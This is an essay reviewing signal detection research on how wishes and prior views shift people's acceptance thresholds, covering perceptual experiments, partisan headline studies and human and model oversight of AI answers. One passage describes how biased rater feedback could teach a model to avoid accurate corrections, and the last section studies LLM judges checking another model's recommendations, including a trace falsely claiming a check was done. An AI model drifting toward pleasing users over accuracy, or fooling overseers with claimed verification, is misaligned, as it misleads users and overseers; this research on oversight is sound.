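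A television is easy to tell from a telephone, so an evidence bias here would probably concern how much weight participants gave each item, how closely they attended to it or how well they remembered it. Their position is closer to that of a rater who can read every sentence of an answer but has to decide how strongly each one supports it.

The bias also depends on a person's state of mind. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, repeated the factory game in the laboratory with 83 people. They told about half the participants to expect to give a speech at the end on a surprise topic, on camera and in front of a panel of judges, and gave them difficult maths problems to solve in 30 seconds. The control group expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems. Reported anxiety rose by 41%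 in the threatened group and fell by 6% in the control group.

The table gives the results of both experiments. The values of d' and c are calculated from the average rates, so they are approximate.

| Group | Welcome factories recognised | Unwelcome factories mistaken for welcome ones | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesiarz and colleagues | 75% | 31% | 1.18 | −0.09 |
| Globig and colleagues, control group | 80% | 28% | 1.42 | −0.13 |
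| Globig and colleagues, threatened group | 76% | 23% | 1.45 | 0.02 |

Threat removed the lean towards the welcome conclusion and left sensitivity almost unchanged. The drift bias was 0.17 in the control group and −0.08 in the threatened group, but the interval for the negative value included zero, so there was no reliable lean in the opposite direction. The speech had nothing to do with factories, so the anxiety itself seems to have changed how people weighed the evidence. Someone frightened about a medical result may therefore be less lenient towards good news than a calmer person who wants it just as much.

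Two of the earlier findings did not replicate. Participants did not differ in how many items they watched before welcome and unwelcome conclusions, and the control group's average starting point was 0.48, slightly on the unwelcome side but not reliably different from neutral. The drift bias and the need for weaker evidence did replicate, so they are better established than early stopping, although a sample of 43 controls may have been too small to detect a small difference in stopping.

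### When the answer itself earns the money

Unlike Leong and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation changes how people respond and where they look, but not how they perceive. Their paper's title states this as a general claim. How far the finding applies to desire depends largely on whether their rewards made people want something to be true.

In the first experiment, 60 participants moved their eyes towards a grey disc on the right of the screen. During the movement the disc split into two, one above the other. Each new disc contained visual noise, and half also contained a faint digit. After about 0.3 seconds the noise and digits vanished, one disc remained, and the participant reported whether it had held a digit. The digits were mostly above 5 in one location and mostly below 5 in the other, and participants knew which was which. They earned the digit's value in points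 for correctly reporting that there was a digit, and 5 points for correctly reporting that there was none. They lost 5 points for any error.

Wolf and colleagues describe participants as motivated to see a digit at the high-value location, while earning the most if they answered accurately. Accuracy does earn the most for a participant who can see perfectly, but when the evidence is poor, these payoffs favour one response over the other, and participants earn the most by moving their criterion. Wolf and colleagues do not report the most profitable criterion, but we can calculate it by dividing the logarithm of the payoff ratio, β, by the observed d'. For a 7, the most frequent digit at the high-value location, β is (5 + 5)/(7 + 5) and d' is 0.63, which gives a criterion of −0.29. For a 3, the most frequent digit at the low-value location, β is (5 + 5)/(3 + 5) and d' is 0.45, which gives 0.50.

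| | High-value location | Low-value location |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent digit | 7 | 3 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Most profitable criterion (our calculation) | −0.29 | 0.50 |

At the high-value location, participants were almost exactly as lenient as the payoffs justified, so a wish for a digit isn't needed to explain their leniency. At the low-value location, they should have demanded much more evidence, but they were, if anything, slightly lenient. The formula predicts a gap of 0.79 between the two criteria, and the observed gap was 0.15. People often move their criterion less than they should, but that would still leave the low-value criterion on the strict side of zero. A general tendency to report digits, combined with a small effect of the payoffs, would explain both criteria. The close match at the high-value location may therefore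 be partly a coincidence.

The statistical evidence for any difference between the criteria is also weak. The one-sided p-value was 0.04, which corresponds to about 0.08 in a two-sided test. The Bayes factor was 1.19, so the data were only 1.19 times as probable if the criteria differed as if they did not. The result for sensitivity was nearly the same, with a one-sided p-value of 0.050 and a Bayes factor of 1.00. This experiment therefore cannot support the claim that motivation moves the criterion but not sensitivity, because the evidence for the two changes is about equally weak.

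The second experiment gives a clearer result. Twenty participants watched two moving dots, one after the other, and reported which was faster. Wolf and colleagues recorded their smooth pursuit, the continuous eye movement people use to follow a moving object. Pursuit normally follows the motion that a person perceives, so it can reveal a change in perception without relying on the person's report. In a first block without rewards, the eye-movement and report measurements agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95.

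In a second block, half of the participants earned 10 cents for correctly reporting that the first dot was faster and 1 cent for correctly reporting that the second was. The other half had the opposite payoffs. Reports shifted strongly towards the higher-paying answer, by 1.75 on an index that compares the two blocks. The participants' eyes did not follow the higher-paying dot as if it were moving faster. The same index for eye movements was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero and significantly smaller than the shift in reports (p = 0.009).

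This is good evidence that the payoffs produced a response bias, but with 20 participants, the Bayes factor favoured no effect on pursuit by only about four to one. Wolf and colleagues also measured pursuit between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds after each dot appeared, so they could have missed a bias that arose later, for instance when participants compared the second dot with their memory of the first.

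The larger problem is again the kind of reward. A correct answer about one dot paid ten times as much as a correct answer about the other, so participants could earn the most by naming the well-paid dot unless they were at least 91% sure that the other was faster. They had no reason to want either dot to be faster, except that they could earn more by correctly naming the well-paid one. The experiment shows that people can follow a payoff without seeing things differently. It does not contradict Leong and colleagues, who removed the payoff for the welcome answer and still found a bias.

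### Where people look

A wish could also change the evidence by changing where people look. In the digit experiment, each disc was 3 degrees from the midline, and participants' eyes landed on average 0.3 degrees closer to the high-value location. The bias was small, but people whose eyes landed closer to the high-value location were better at detecting digits there and worse at detecting them at the other location. Once Wolf and colleagues accounted for where the eyes landed, sensitivity no longer differed between the locations. A separate measure of attention, based on how faint a striped pattern participants could still judge at each location, also showed no difference.

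Wolf and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether gaze could explain the older findings with ambiguous pictures. In the third experiment, 16 people viewed blends of faces and houses, as well as four well-known ambiguous drawings, including the seal and donkey. They pressed a button whenever the picture seemed to change. Their gaze usually shifted first. With the blended pictures, it began to shift about a third of a second before they reported the change, and people looked towards the eyes of the face shortly before the face became dominant. When the researchers asked them to try to see one interpretation, without mentioning eye movements, where they looked also depended on which one they were trying to see.

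The fourth experiment tested whether gaze was a cause. Wolf and colleagues had 24 people fixate one of two places in each picture, shown for about 0.3 seconds. When people fixated a point between the eyes, a blend containing 43% face looked evenly balanced. When they fixated a prominent feature of the house, the balance point was 49% face. Where people fixated also influenced what they saw in the ambiguous drawings taken together, but the effect was not significant for the seal and donkey drawing (p = 0.11), which Balcetis and Dunning had used.

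These experiments show that gaze can produce what looks like wishful seeing, including with pictures much like those Leong and colleagues used, but not that it did so in the earlier studies, because nobody in the third or fourth experiment had a reason to want one interpretation. In Leong and colleagues' study, regions that help control attention and eye movements were more active when participants gave the welcome answer, which is consistent with gaze playing a role. Settling this would require repeating the betting experiment while controlling where participants look.

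If gaze explains the bias, desire would still be changing more than what people report. A participant who looks mainly at the eyes because they want to see a face receives more evidence for a face. Similarly, someone reading text could dwell on the passages that support a pleasing answer, skim the rest, and then honestly report that the evidence looked good.

### Does sensitivity really stay the same?

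The digit experiment tied rewards to both locations and responses. Participants earned more for a digit at the high-value location than for one elsewhere, and they also earned more for reporting it there than for reporting its absence. *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* (Sengupta and Sridharan, 2025) separated the two. Its 24 participants saw a striped patch on each side of the screen. Both patches disappeared briefly and returned, and the participant reported whether the patch on one side had changed orientation.

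In one type of session, correct answers on one side sometimes earned more and sometimes less than those on the comparison side, but correct "yes" and "no" answers earned the same. In the other type, average rewards were the same on both sides, but on one side correct "yes" answers sometimes earned more than correct "no" answers and sometimes less. Rewards on the comparison side never changed. Participants had to learn from feedback when the rewards had switched.

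| What the reward depended on | Side | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (higher minus lower pay on the varied side) | Varied | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| | Comparison | −0.60 | 0.01 |
| Response ("yes" favoured minus "no" favoured) | Varied | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| | Comparison | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Rewards for a location changed sensitivity and had no reliable effect on the criterion, while rewards for a response changed the criterion and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The pattern was nearly identical when participants lost money for errors instead of gaining it for correct answers. Scalp recordings showed the usual electrical signs of spatial attention only when the rewards depended on location. The gain in sensitivity on one side came with a loss on the other, as one would expect if people have a limited amount of attention to divide.

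A reward therefore shifts the criterion but not sensitivity when one response earns a larger reward than another. Sensitivity does change when a reward gives people a reason to attend to one thing more than another. A rater who cares about a topic might check answers on it more carefully, and so judge them with greater sensitivity, but still be too ready to accept the pleasing ones. A study that compares topics the rater cares about with topics the rater doesn't may therefore find changes in both sensitivity and criterion.

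A biased criterion can also lower measured d', even if the person sees just as well as before. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a correct answer earned three points for one side and one point for the other. In others, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right. Measured d' was lower than with neutral cues by about 0.1 to 0.2 when rewards favoured one side and by about 0.2 to 0.3 when expectations did.

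Zheng and colleagues explain this through variation in the cut-off. People can't hold a biased cut-off in exactly the same place on every trial, and in the researchers' model it varies more the further it is from neutral. This variation adds noise to the verdicts. Suppose a person's true d' is 1 and their cut-off varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured d' is then 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 0.89, although the person's evidence has not changed. In four of the five conditions Zheng and colleagues studied, people whose cut-off shifted more also had larger drops in d'.

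A small fall in d' alongside a shifted criterion is therefore weak evidence that a wish has damaged someone's judgement. The same caution applies to a result in *The left inferior frontal gyrus is involved in adjusting response bias* (Reckless, Ousdal and colleagues, 2014). The 24 participants saw six line drawings for about a quarter of a second and reported whether one of them showed an animal. Immediately afterwards, a cue told them whether 10 Norwegian kroner (about $1.50) depended on the answer. They could win the money by being right in one session and lose it by being wrong in the other.

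The payoffs favoured neither response, and animals were present half the time, so the best criterion was zero throughout. Participants still became more willing to report an animal when money was at stake. The criterion fell from 0.25 to 0.08 when they could win money and from 0.31 to 0.13 when they could lose it. Measured d' also fell, from 1.20 to 1.09 with possible wins and from 1.43 to 1.19 with possible losses, but the overall effect on d' was not significant (p = 0.07).

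Nobody in this experiment had a reason to prefer "animal" to "no animal". The shift came from having something at stake, and it brought participants closer to the best criterion. A study that compares people who care about the answer with people who don't may therefore find a lower criterion among those who care, even if they don't wish for a particular answer. The betting and factory experiments avoid this problem because their participants always had something at stake and only the answer they wished for varied.

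Reckless and colleagues also asked participants how far they had used a different strategy when money was at stake. Their answers did not correlate significantly with the actual change in criterion for either possible gains (0.24) or possible losses (−0.17). With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result gives little reason to trust people's own accounts of whether their threshold has moved.

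### Outcome desire compared with payoffs

Several kinds of evidence indicate that the shift caused by payoffs is a response bias. Rewards that favour one answer move the criterion in the profitable direction, while pursuit eye movements stay the same, as did the reproduced lines in earlier experiments. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, rewards also moved the criterion when participants learned of them only after the dots had gone, too late to change how they looked at the dots. There was no clear difference between this shift and the one produced by rewards announced before the dots appeared.

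Payoffs also move the criterion less than they should under the formula. When one side paid three times as much as the other, the typical criterion in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was 0.19 to 0.30 from neutral, while the most profitable one was about 0.7 away. The cues about likelihood justified a similar shift, and participants moved their criterion much further in response to them, to between 0.55 and 0.75 from neutral. Zheng and colleagues mention the usual explanation that people care about being right and are reluctant to sacrifice accuracy for a reward. This suggests that a rater who expects pleasing answers to be correct may become more lenient than one who merely gains by accepting them.

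Outcome desire also moves the criterion, even when the shift costs people money. This result has appeared in two quite different tasks, each with a replication. The shifts were small. The criterion moved about 0.1 standard deviations from neutral in the factory game and roughly 0.1 to 0.15 in the betting experiment, where we take half the distance between the criteria under opposite wishes. For a rater with a d' of 1, a criterion of −0.1 instead of zero would raise the acceptance of correct answers from 69% to 73% and of incorrect answers from 31% to 34%. The stakes were only a few cents or points, so we can infer little about how far a person's criterion might move when the question concerns their health or politics.

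It is less certain how desire for an outcome affects perceptual decisions than how payoffs do. Both research groups found that a bias in the drift rate explained more of the data than a shift in the starting point, and Leong and colleagues' brain recordings also suggest a bias in the evidence. But participants in both tasks knew what they wanted before they saw any evidence, so their wish had time to influence what they attended to. Revealing the bet only after the picture had disappeared would prevent this. If the bias remained, it would have to come from a later stage, such as memory or the choice of response.

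The claim that a wish leaves sensitivity unchanged has been tested less for desired outcomes than for payoffs. In the factory game, every participant wanted one of the two answers in every round, so the results give one d' for each group and no comparison with people who did not care which factory they were in. The threatened and control groups had similar values of d', which is encouraging, but that comparison tests the effect of anxiety, because participants in both groups had a wish. A direct test would give the same participants some rounds with an investment and some without, and compare their sensitivity between the two kinds of round.

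## Does the same shift appear when people judge written claims?

Checking an AI answer means reading sentences and comparing them with what one already knows, which is closer to judging a news headline than to judging a blended photograph. Psychologists who study misinformation have applied signal detection theory to headlines, with a true headline as the signal and the response "true" as acceptance. They call a headline congenial if it favours the reader's political side or agrees with the reader's attitude, and uncongenial if it does the opposite. They subtract the criterion for congenial headlines from the criterion for uncongenial ones and call the difference partisan bias, or myside bias when the topic is not party politics. A positive difference means that the reader accepts congenial headlines on less evidence.

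### Thresholds for congenial and uncongenial headlines

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022) published an early analysis of this kind in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. They reanalysed existing data and found a much lower threshold for congenial news. But the false headlines carried the names of dubious outlets and the true ones those of mainstream outlets, so participants may have been judging the outlet rather than the claim.

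In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) showed people headlines without naming the outlets. They ran four experiments with 2,423 American Democrats and Republicans, and filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. In the first experiment, each participant read 60 headlines taken from the internet. Thirty were true and 30 were false, and each set had 15 that favoured Democrats and 15 that favoured Republicans. One group of 185 participants judged whether each headline was true, and another 188 said whether they would share it online.

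Among the people who judged truth, the criterion differed reliably between congenial and uncongenial headlines, but d' did not. The average gap between the two criteria was about 1.2 times its standard deviation across participants. If the gaps follow a bell curve, nearly nine in ten people would have leaned towards their own side. In the other three experiments the gap was 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. People with a larger bias were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones, as the correlation between bias and overall sensitivity in truth judgements ranged from −0.02 to 0.17.

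Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, give the size of the gap in the units used for c. In their first study, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines. In their second, 222 people in Britain and the United States judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines, half of them favourable to vaccination. The myside bias was 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines. From these figures and the overall averages, we can estimate how often participants accepted each kind of claim, if we assume that d' was the same for congenial and uncongenial claims:

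| | Political headlines | Vaccine statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Criterion, congenial claims | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Criterion, uncongenial claims | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Congenial and true: accepted | 58% | 82% |
| Congenial and false: accepted | 38% | 38% |
| Uncongenial and true: accepted | 33% | 50% |
| Uncongenial and false: accepted | 17% | 11% |

The estimates fit the published totals to within about a percentage point. In the betting experiment on the perception of faces and scenes, the criteria under opposite wishes differed by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Here the difference is about three times as large.

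### Does sensitivity change as well?

Three other studies estimated the effect of congeniality on both measures. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 Americans 32 headlines formatted as Facebook posts and paid them five pence for each correct judgement. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, asked 1,353 Argentine voters to judge 30 statements by politicians that a fact-checking organisation had already classified. A separate sample of 1,210 people rated how well each statement fitted the views of the left and the right. This study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had any results. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, in *When Politics Trumps Truth*,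 used headlines for and against Donald Trump.

| Study | What the figures compare | Shift towards acceptance | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan and colleagues | A difference of two standard deviations in congeniality | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Perez Santangelo and Solovey | A difference of one standard deviation in congeniality | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | Congenial and uncongenial headlines | 0.70 | 0.10 |

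In all three studies the criterion moved more than sensitivity did, and in the last two it moved about seven or eight times as much. In Sultan and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for the change in d' ran from −0.19 to 0.02, which is compatible with no change. The other two studies found that sensitivity was slightly higher for congenial claims, a difference that was statistically reliable. People may know more about the claims their own side makes, or unequal variance may have produced the difference, since it can produce a change in d' as small as 0.1. None of the three studies supports the idea that agreeing with a claim makes people much worse at judging it.

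Sensitivity can still differ between groups of people. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines*, a 2024 signal detection analysis of three experiments with 961 people, found that sensitivity to the truth varied with people's attitudes towards the vaccines. It also found a strong bias towards claims that matched those attitudes. A researcher who compared a claim's supporters with its opponents could therefore mistake a difference in knowledge for an effect of wanting the claim to be true. Comparing the same person's judgements of congenial and uncongenial claims avoids this.

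### More time to think

Sultan and colleagues gave about half their participants six seconds per headline and the rest as long as they liked. The deadline lowered discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, but the effect of congeniality on response bias was the same in both groups (estimated difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.08). The deadline should have changed this effect if readers were lenient because they stopped checking congenial claims early or rechecked uncongenial ones.

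The second experiment by Gawronski and colleagues gave a similar result. Some participants had seven seconds to report their first reaction, while others had no time limit and were told to think carefully. Careful thought slightly raised sensitivity in truth judgements but did not reliably change partisan bias. These results count against selective checking as the main cause, at least for single sentences. A long AI answer gives a rater far more opportunity to check selectively.

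People who are habitually more reflective are not less biased either. Researchers measure this habit with short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Hubeny and colleagues found that high scorers had better sensitivity but no reliable difference in myside bias. In Schwalbe and colleagues' main sample, high scorers had a larger gap between the two thresholds than low scorers (about 0.8 versus 0.6). Sultan and colleagues found the same tendency only without a deadline, and Perez Santangelo and Solovey could not establish it. A developer who selects reflective raters may therefore get better discrimination without a more even threshold.

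### Judging accuracy before deciding to share

People can give an answer a thumbs-up without judging whether it is correct, and they can share a headline the same way. In the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people deciding whether to share headlines were about as likely to share false ones as true ones. They were more cautious overall than the people judging truth, but their caution did not make the headlines they chose more accurate. Both groups showed about the same partisan bias.

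The fourth experiment tested whether asking about truth first would improve sharing decisions. All 569 participants decided which headlines they would share, and about half had to judge each headline true or false immediately beforehand. Gawronski and colleagues predicted that this would raise sensitivity in sharing decisions without changing partisan bias. Sensitivity rose, but barely enough to count as a small effect. Partisan bias changed more, contrary to their prediction. The gap between the thresholds fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 of its standard deviation, because people became more reluctant to share in general and especially reluctant to share congenial headlines.

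The bias in truth judgements was still large, at about 1.0 standard deviation. Answering the accuracy question first seems to have made people consider some of their doubts when deciding what to share, but they had too few doubts about congenial headlines. Even after calling a headline true or false, they distinguished true from false headlines much less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. If raters behave similarly, a separate question about correctness would make their preferences depend somewhat more on correctness, but the answers to that question would also be biased.

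### Rejecting unwelcome truths

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that people are much more likely to reject true claims that conflict with their views than to accept false claims that agree with them. Discussions of misinformation usually concern the second error. In the estimates from Hubeny and colleagues' data, participants rejected 67% of uncongenial true headlines about politics and accepted 38% of congenial false ones. For vaccines, the figures were 50% and 38%.

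An accurate correction is unwelcome to a rater who holds the mistaken belief. Suppose a user believes that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and the model correctly replies that it is not. If the user judged this reply as participants judged unwelcome vaccine statements, they would mark it wrong about half the time. This feedback would teach a model to avoid corrections even if the user never rewarded a flattering mistake. A developer who checks only for false answers that raters accepted would miss these cases, in which raters rejected accurate answers.

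Whether raters would show the same imbalance depends on how suspicious they are in general. If people tell true from false equally well for welcome and unwelcome claims, they reject unwelcome truths more often than they accept welcome falsehoods whenever their two thresholds average above zero. That average was 0.38 for politics and 0.15 for vaccines. It was close to zero in Schwalbe and colleagues' data, and a rough calculation from their figures gives a rate of 57% for both errors.

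Participants in a headline study have good reason to be suspicious. Sultan and colleagues, who also found a general lean towards "false", suggest that people may have expected more false news than true, or preferred missing a true story to believing a false one. Users of a capable chatbot probably expect most answers to be right. If that expectation lowered both thresholds for the vaccine statements by 0.5, people would reject 31% of unwelcome truths and accept 58% of welcome falsehoods. The myside bias would still be 0.90, but accepting welcome falsehoods would now be the more common error.

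Schwalbe and colleagues use a related comparison that is easy to confuse with this one. People rated how likely headlines were to be true on a five-point scale. When headlines agreed with their politics, their ratings were 1.27 points higher for real headlines and 1.07 points higher for fake ones. Schwalbe and colleagues describe this difference as greater resistance to truth than susceptibility to falsehood. It is arithmetically the same as their finding that people told real from fake slightly better when the headlines were congenial. The difference can therefore occur without any general suspicion, and it does not show that people made more errors of one kind than the other.

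### Desire or prior knowledge?

These studies all relied on views that participants already held, rather than randomly assigning people to want a claim to be true, so they could not separate desire from expectation. This is the main objection to treating myside bias as evidence of wishful judgement.

According to the formula for the best cut-off, a person with no wish for a pleasing answer would have the thresholds observed on the vaccine statements if they expected 59% of congenial claims and 33% of uncongenial ones to be true. On the political headlines, where d' was lower, expectations of 49% and 41% would be enough. Half of the claims of each kind were true, but participants had no way to know that from everyday experience. It seems ordinary for people to expect the share of true claims to be eight percentage points higher on their own side than on the other.

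In Sultan and colleagues' study, having seen or heard of a headline before moved response bias in the same direction as congeniality, but by 1.50, about seven times as much on a comparable scale. A person who mostly reads news from one side will recognise more of that side's claims, true or false. The analysis included both factors, so the 0.21 for congeniality is an estimate for equally familiar headlines. Familiarity therefore leaves some of the bias unexplained, though participants reported whether they knew a headline only after judging it, and believing it may have made it feel familiar. Schwalbe and colleagues invented the fake headlines in their study, so nobody could have seen them before, yet readers still rated them higher when they agreed with the readers' politics. This rules out memory of the story as the explanation, but not broader expectations, because an invented story can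 still fit what a reader already believes about a politician.

Supporters of a motivational explanation argue that accepting congenial claims protects beliefs central to people's identity and makes them feel better about themselves. Gawronski and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 751 people. Some wrote about why their most important personal value mattered to them, which should make them feel secure and reduce the need for protection. Others described a time when they had failed to live up to that value. The second group should be more biased if motivation causes the bias, whereas the first group should be more biased if prior beliefs cause it, because writing about a value also increases confidence in one's own views.

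The exercise changed both feelings and confidence, but the two groups had almost the same partisan bias (p = 0.82). The two effects could have cancelled each other out. In further analysis of the truth judgements, people who were more confident in their views were more biased (standardised coefficient 0.17, p = 0.005). People who felt better about themselves tended to be less biased, but this association was weaker and uncertain (−0.11, p = 0.06). In the first experiment, too, people who thought they were good at spotting made-up news were more biased (correlation 0.25). Gawronski and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for the prior-beliefs explanation. The support is weak because confidence might itself result from wanting to be right, and because neither confidence nor feeling better about oneself was associated with bias in sharing decisions.

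Measures of personality have not shown whether motivation or strong prior beliefs cause myside bias. Hubeny and colleagues predicted that if motivation is responsible, people with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong should be more biased. The bias should instead be larger in people prone to overconfidence, and smaller in those who readily admit they could be wrong, if strong prior beliefs are responsible. None of the 15 traits they measured was reliably associated with myside bias in both studies. This result counts about equally against both explanations, or perhaps against the assumption that such general traits indicate what someone wants or expects on a particular topic.

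Another finding could reflect either expectations or wishes. The best predictor of partisan bias in Schwalbe and colleagues' study was the belief that one's political allies are more objective than one's opponents. Someone who holds this belief expects their own side to be more accurate, and so has reason to put more trust in claims that favour it. But few people form the belief by checking both sides equally, and they may hold it partly because they want their allies to be right. A person's judgement can therefore follow from expectations that earlier wishes helped to form.

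A claim can also fit a reader's views even when the reader doesn't want it to be true. A person who opposes vaccination will find a report of dangerous side effects congenial, but may have vaccinated relatives and hope the report is false. A supporter of one party may believe a story about corruption in the other without being glad it happened. Headline studies count all such claims as congenial, so they measure agreement with a reader's views more directly than they measure desire.

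The published evidence therefore establishes that the threshold shifts for congenial claims much more firmly than it establishes why. Perez Santangelo and Solovey say it is unclear whether partisan bias comes from motivation or from sensible use of prior knowledge. Their own design could not separate the two, because participants saw each politician's name and photograph and could rely on how honest they thought that politician was. The full title of *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) adds that myside bias and partisanship are better explanations than analytical thinking, which leaves open where the bias comes from. The most recent review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), first considers whether people accept a false claim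 because of low sensitivity, a low overall threshold or myside bias, and then separately considers the psychological causes of each.

### A design that could separate them

A study of written claims could isolate desire by adapting the design of the betting and factory experiments. Researchers would choose factual claims on obscure subjects, make sure that half were true, and tell participants this proportion. For each claim, a random draw would decide whether the participant gains money if it is true, gains money if it is false, or has no stake. As in those experiments, the gain would not depend on the participant's answer, and correct answers would earn a separate reward. Because the stakes are assigned at random, prior knowledge would be the same on average in all three conditions.

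If desire contributes to myside bias, the criterion should be lower for claims that participants want to be true than for claims they want to be false. If the bias comes only from prior knowledge, the criterion should be the same for both. Comparing these claims with those that have no stake would show whether having any wish changes d', which the factory game could not test. Researchers could also vary expectation separately, by telling participants that 70% of the claims in one set are true and 30% in another, and then compare the effects of wishing and expecting on the same scale.

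If each person judges 40 claims per condition with a d' of about 1, and people's true shifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, such an experiment would need about 100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in the criterion. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in d' would take about 300 participants. The main limitation would be the low stakes, since a few dollars on an obscure fact may produce a much weaker wish than a political loyalty or a worrying symptom. Researchers could partly address this by asking participants which of two charities they care about, then letting the random draw decide which one benefits.

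## Do people judging AI outputs show a shifted criterion?

No published experiment appears to have varied whether raters want an AI answer to be correct and then measured both sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c). The claim that wanting an AI answer to be correct lowers the criterion without changing sensitivity is therefore an inference from experiments with pictures, factories and headlines. Some studies measure sensitivity and the criterion when a person or a model checks AI output, but the checker has no reason to want a particular verdict. Others show people answers that agree or disagree with them and record how much they like the answers, but not whether they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

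### When the signal is an error

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for studying how people supervise AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. To study how well people detect unfairness, a researcher must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise there is no way to score their judgments as right or wrong. Detecting errors is not enough to prevent harm, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the person must also be able to intervene effectively.

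In this framework the signal is an error and "yes" means reporting it, which reverses the convention used so far. Someone with a low criterion for reporting errors therefore has a high criterion for accepting answers. If an overseer rejects a share h of flawed answers and a share f of correct ones, they accept a share H = 1 − f of correct answers and F = 1 − h of flawed ones. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d' stays the same and c changes sign.

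### Recommendations lower the threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides the clearest measurements from people. Its 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading words that seemed to fit. A control group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, one by itself, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The AI output was right 70% of the time.

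| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The type of help had no significant effect on d' or on overall accuracy. Benk and Miller call the threshold shift a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy would not have revealed it. Participants given a plain recommendation also decided fastest, in 29 seconds on average, compared with 48 seconds for those who explored evidence without a recommendation.

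These participants had no reason to want a theme to be present, so the study shows that a criterion can shift without such a wish. The study also defined the signal as the presence of a theme, not the correctness of the AI's answer. When a participant agreed with the AI's wrong report that a theme was absent, the study counted a miss, even though the participant had accepted an incorrect answer. The lower criterion therefore means that participants reported themes more readily, not necessarily that they trusted the AI more.

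Some of the shift may have been sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that someone with a decision aid should use a lower criterion when the aid reports a signal and a higher one when it does not. The control group's criterion was about 1.16, which is very strict. Suppose a participant starts there with a d' of 1, and the aid is right 70% of the time whichever verdict it gives. Each verdict changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so the participant should lower the criterion by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, when the aid reports a signal and raise it by the same amount when it does not.

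The result is a criterion of 0.31 when the AI reports a theme and 2.01 when it does not. Across both kinds of trial, the participant detects 42% of the themes and reports 7% of the absent ones, for an overall c of 0.85. So even though this participant trusts both kinds of recommendation equally, c drops by 0.31, about as much as Benk and Miller found. The drop occurs because a person who is already very strict has few "yes" responses left to lose. But this participant's d' would also rise to 1.30, and the experiment found no such gain. Participants in the experiment may have given too little weight to recommendations that a theme was absent, or may have relied on the AI instead of doing some of their own checking. With only ten trials in each phase, d' was also hard to measure precisely.

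Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their participants were lay people, so the result is better evidence about puzzle knowledge than about professional reviewers.

### AI overseers become stricter

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a procedural trace, meaning a description of the steps behind an answer, affects the model doing the checking. The judges were five language models, not people.

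Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from reviews and another model's recommendation, which either met every requirement or violated exactly one. The overseer could always see the review that revealed the violation. Chen and colleagues varied only the trace and whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. The longest trace included a statement that the model had verified the requirement that the flawed recommendation violated.

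The table gives the results for unlabelled excerpts, converted so that the signal is a correct answer and "yes" means accepting it.

| Trace | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra statement | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

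We can check the first row with a more exact figure from Chen and colleagues, whose overseers accepted 1.4% of flawed answers when they had no trace. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.014) is −2.20, d' is 2.48 and c is 0.96. The published values are slightly smaller because they include the usual correction for extreme rates.

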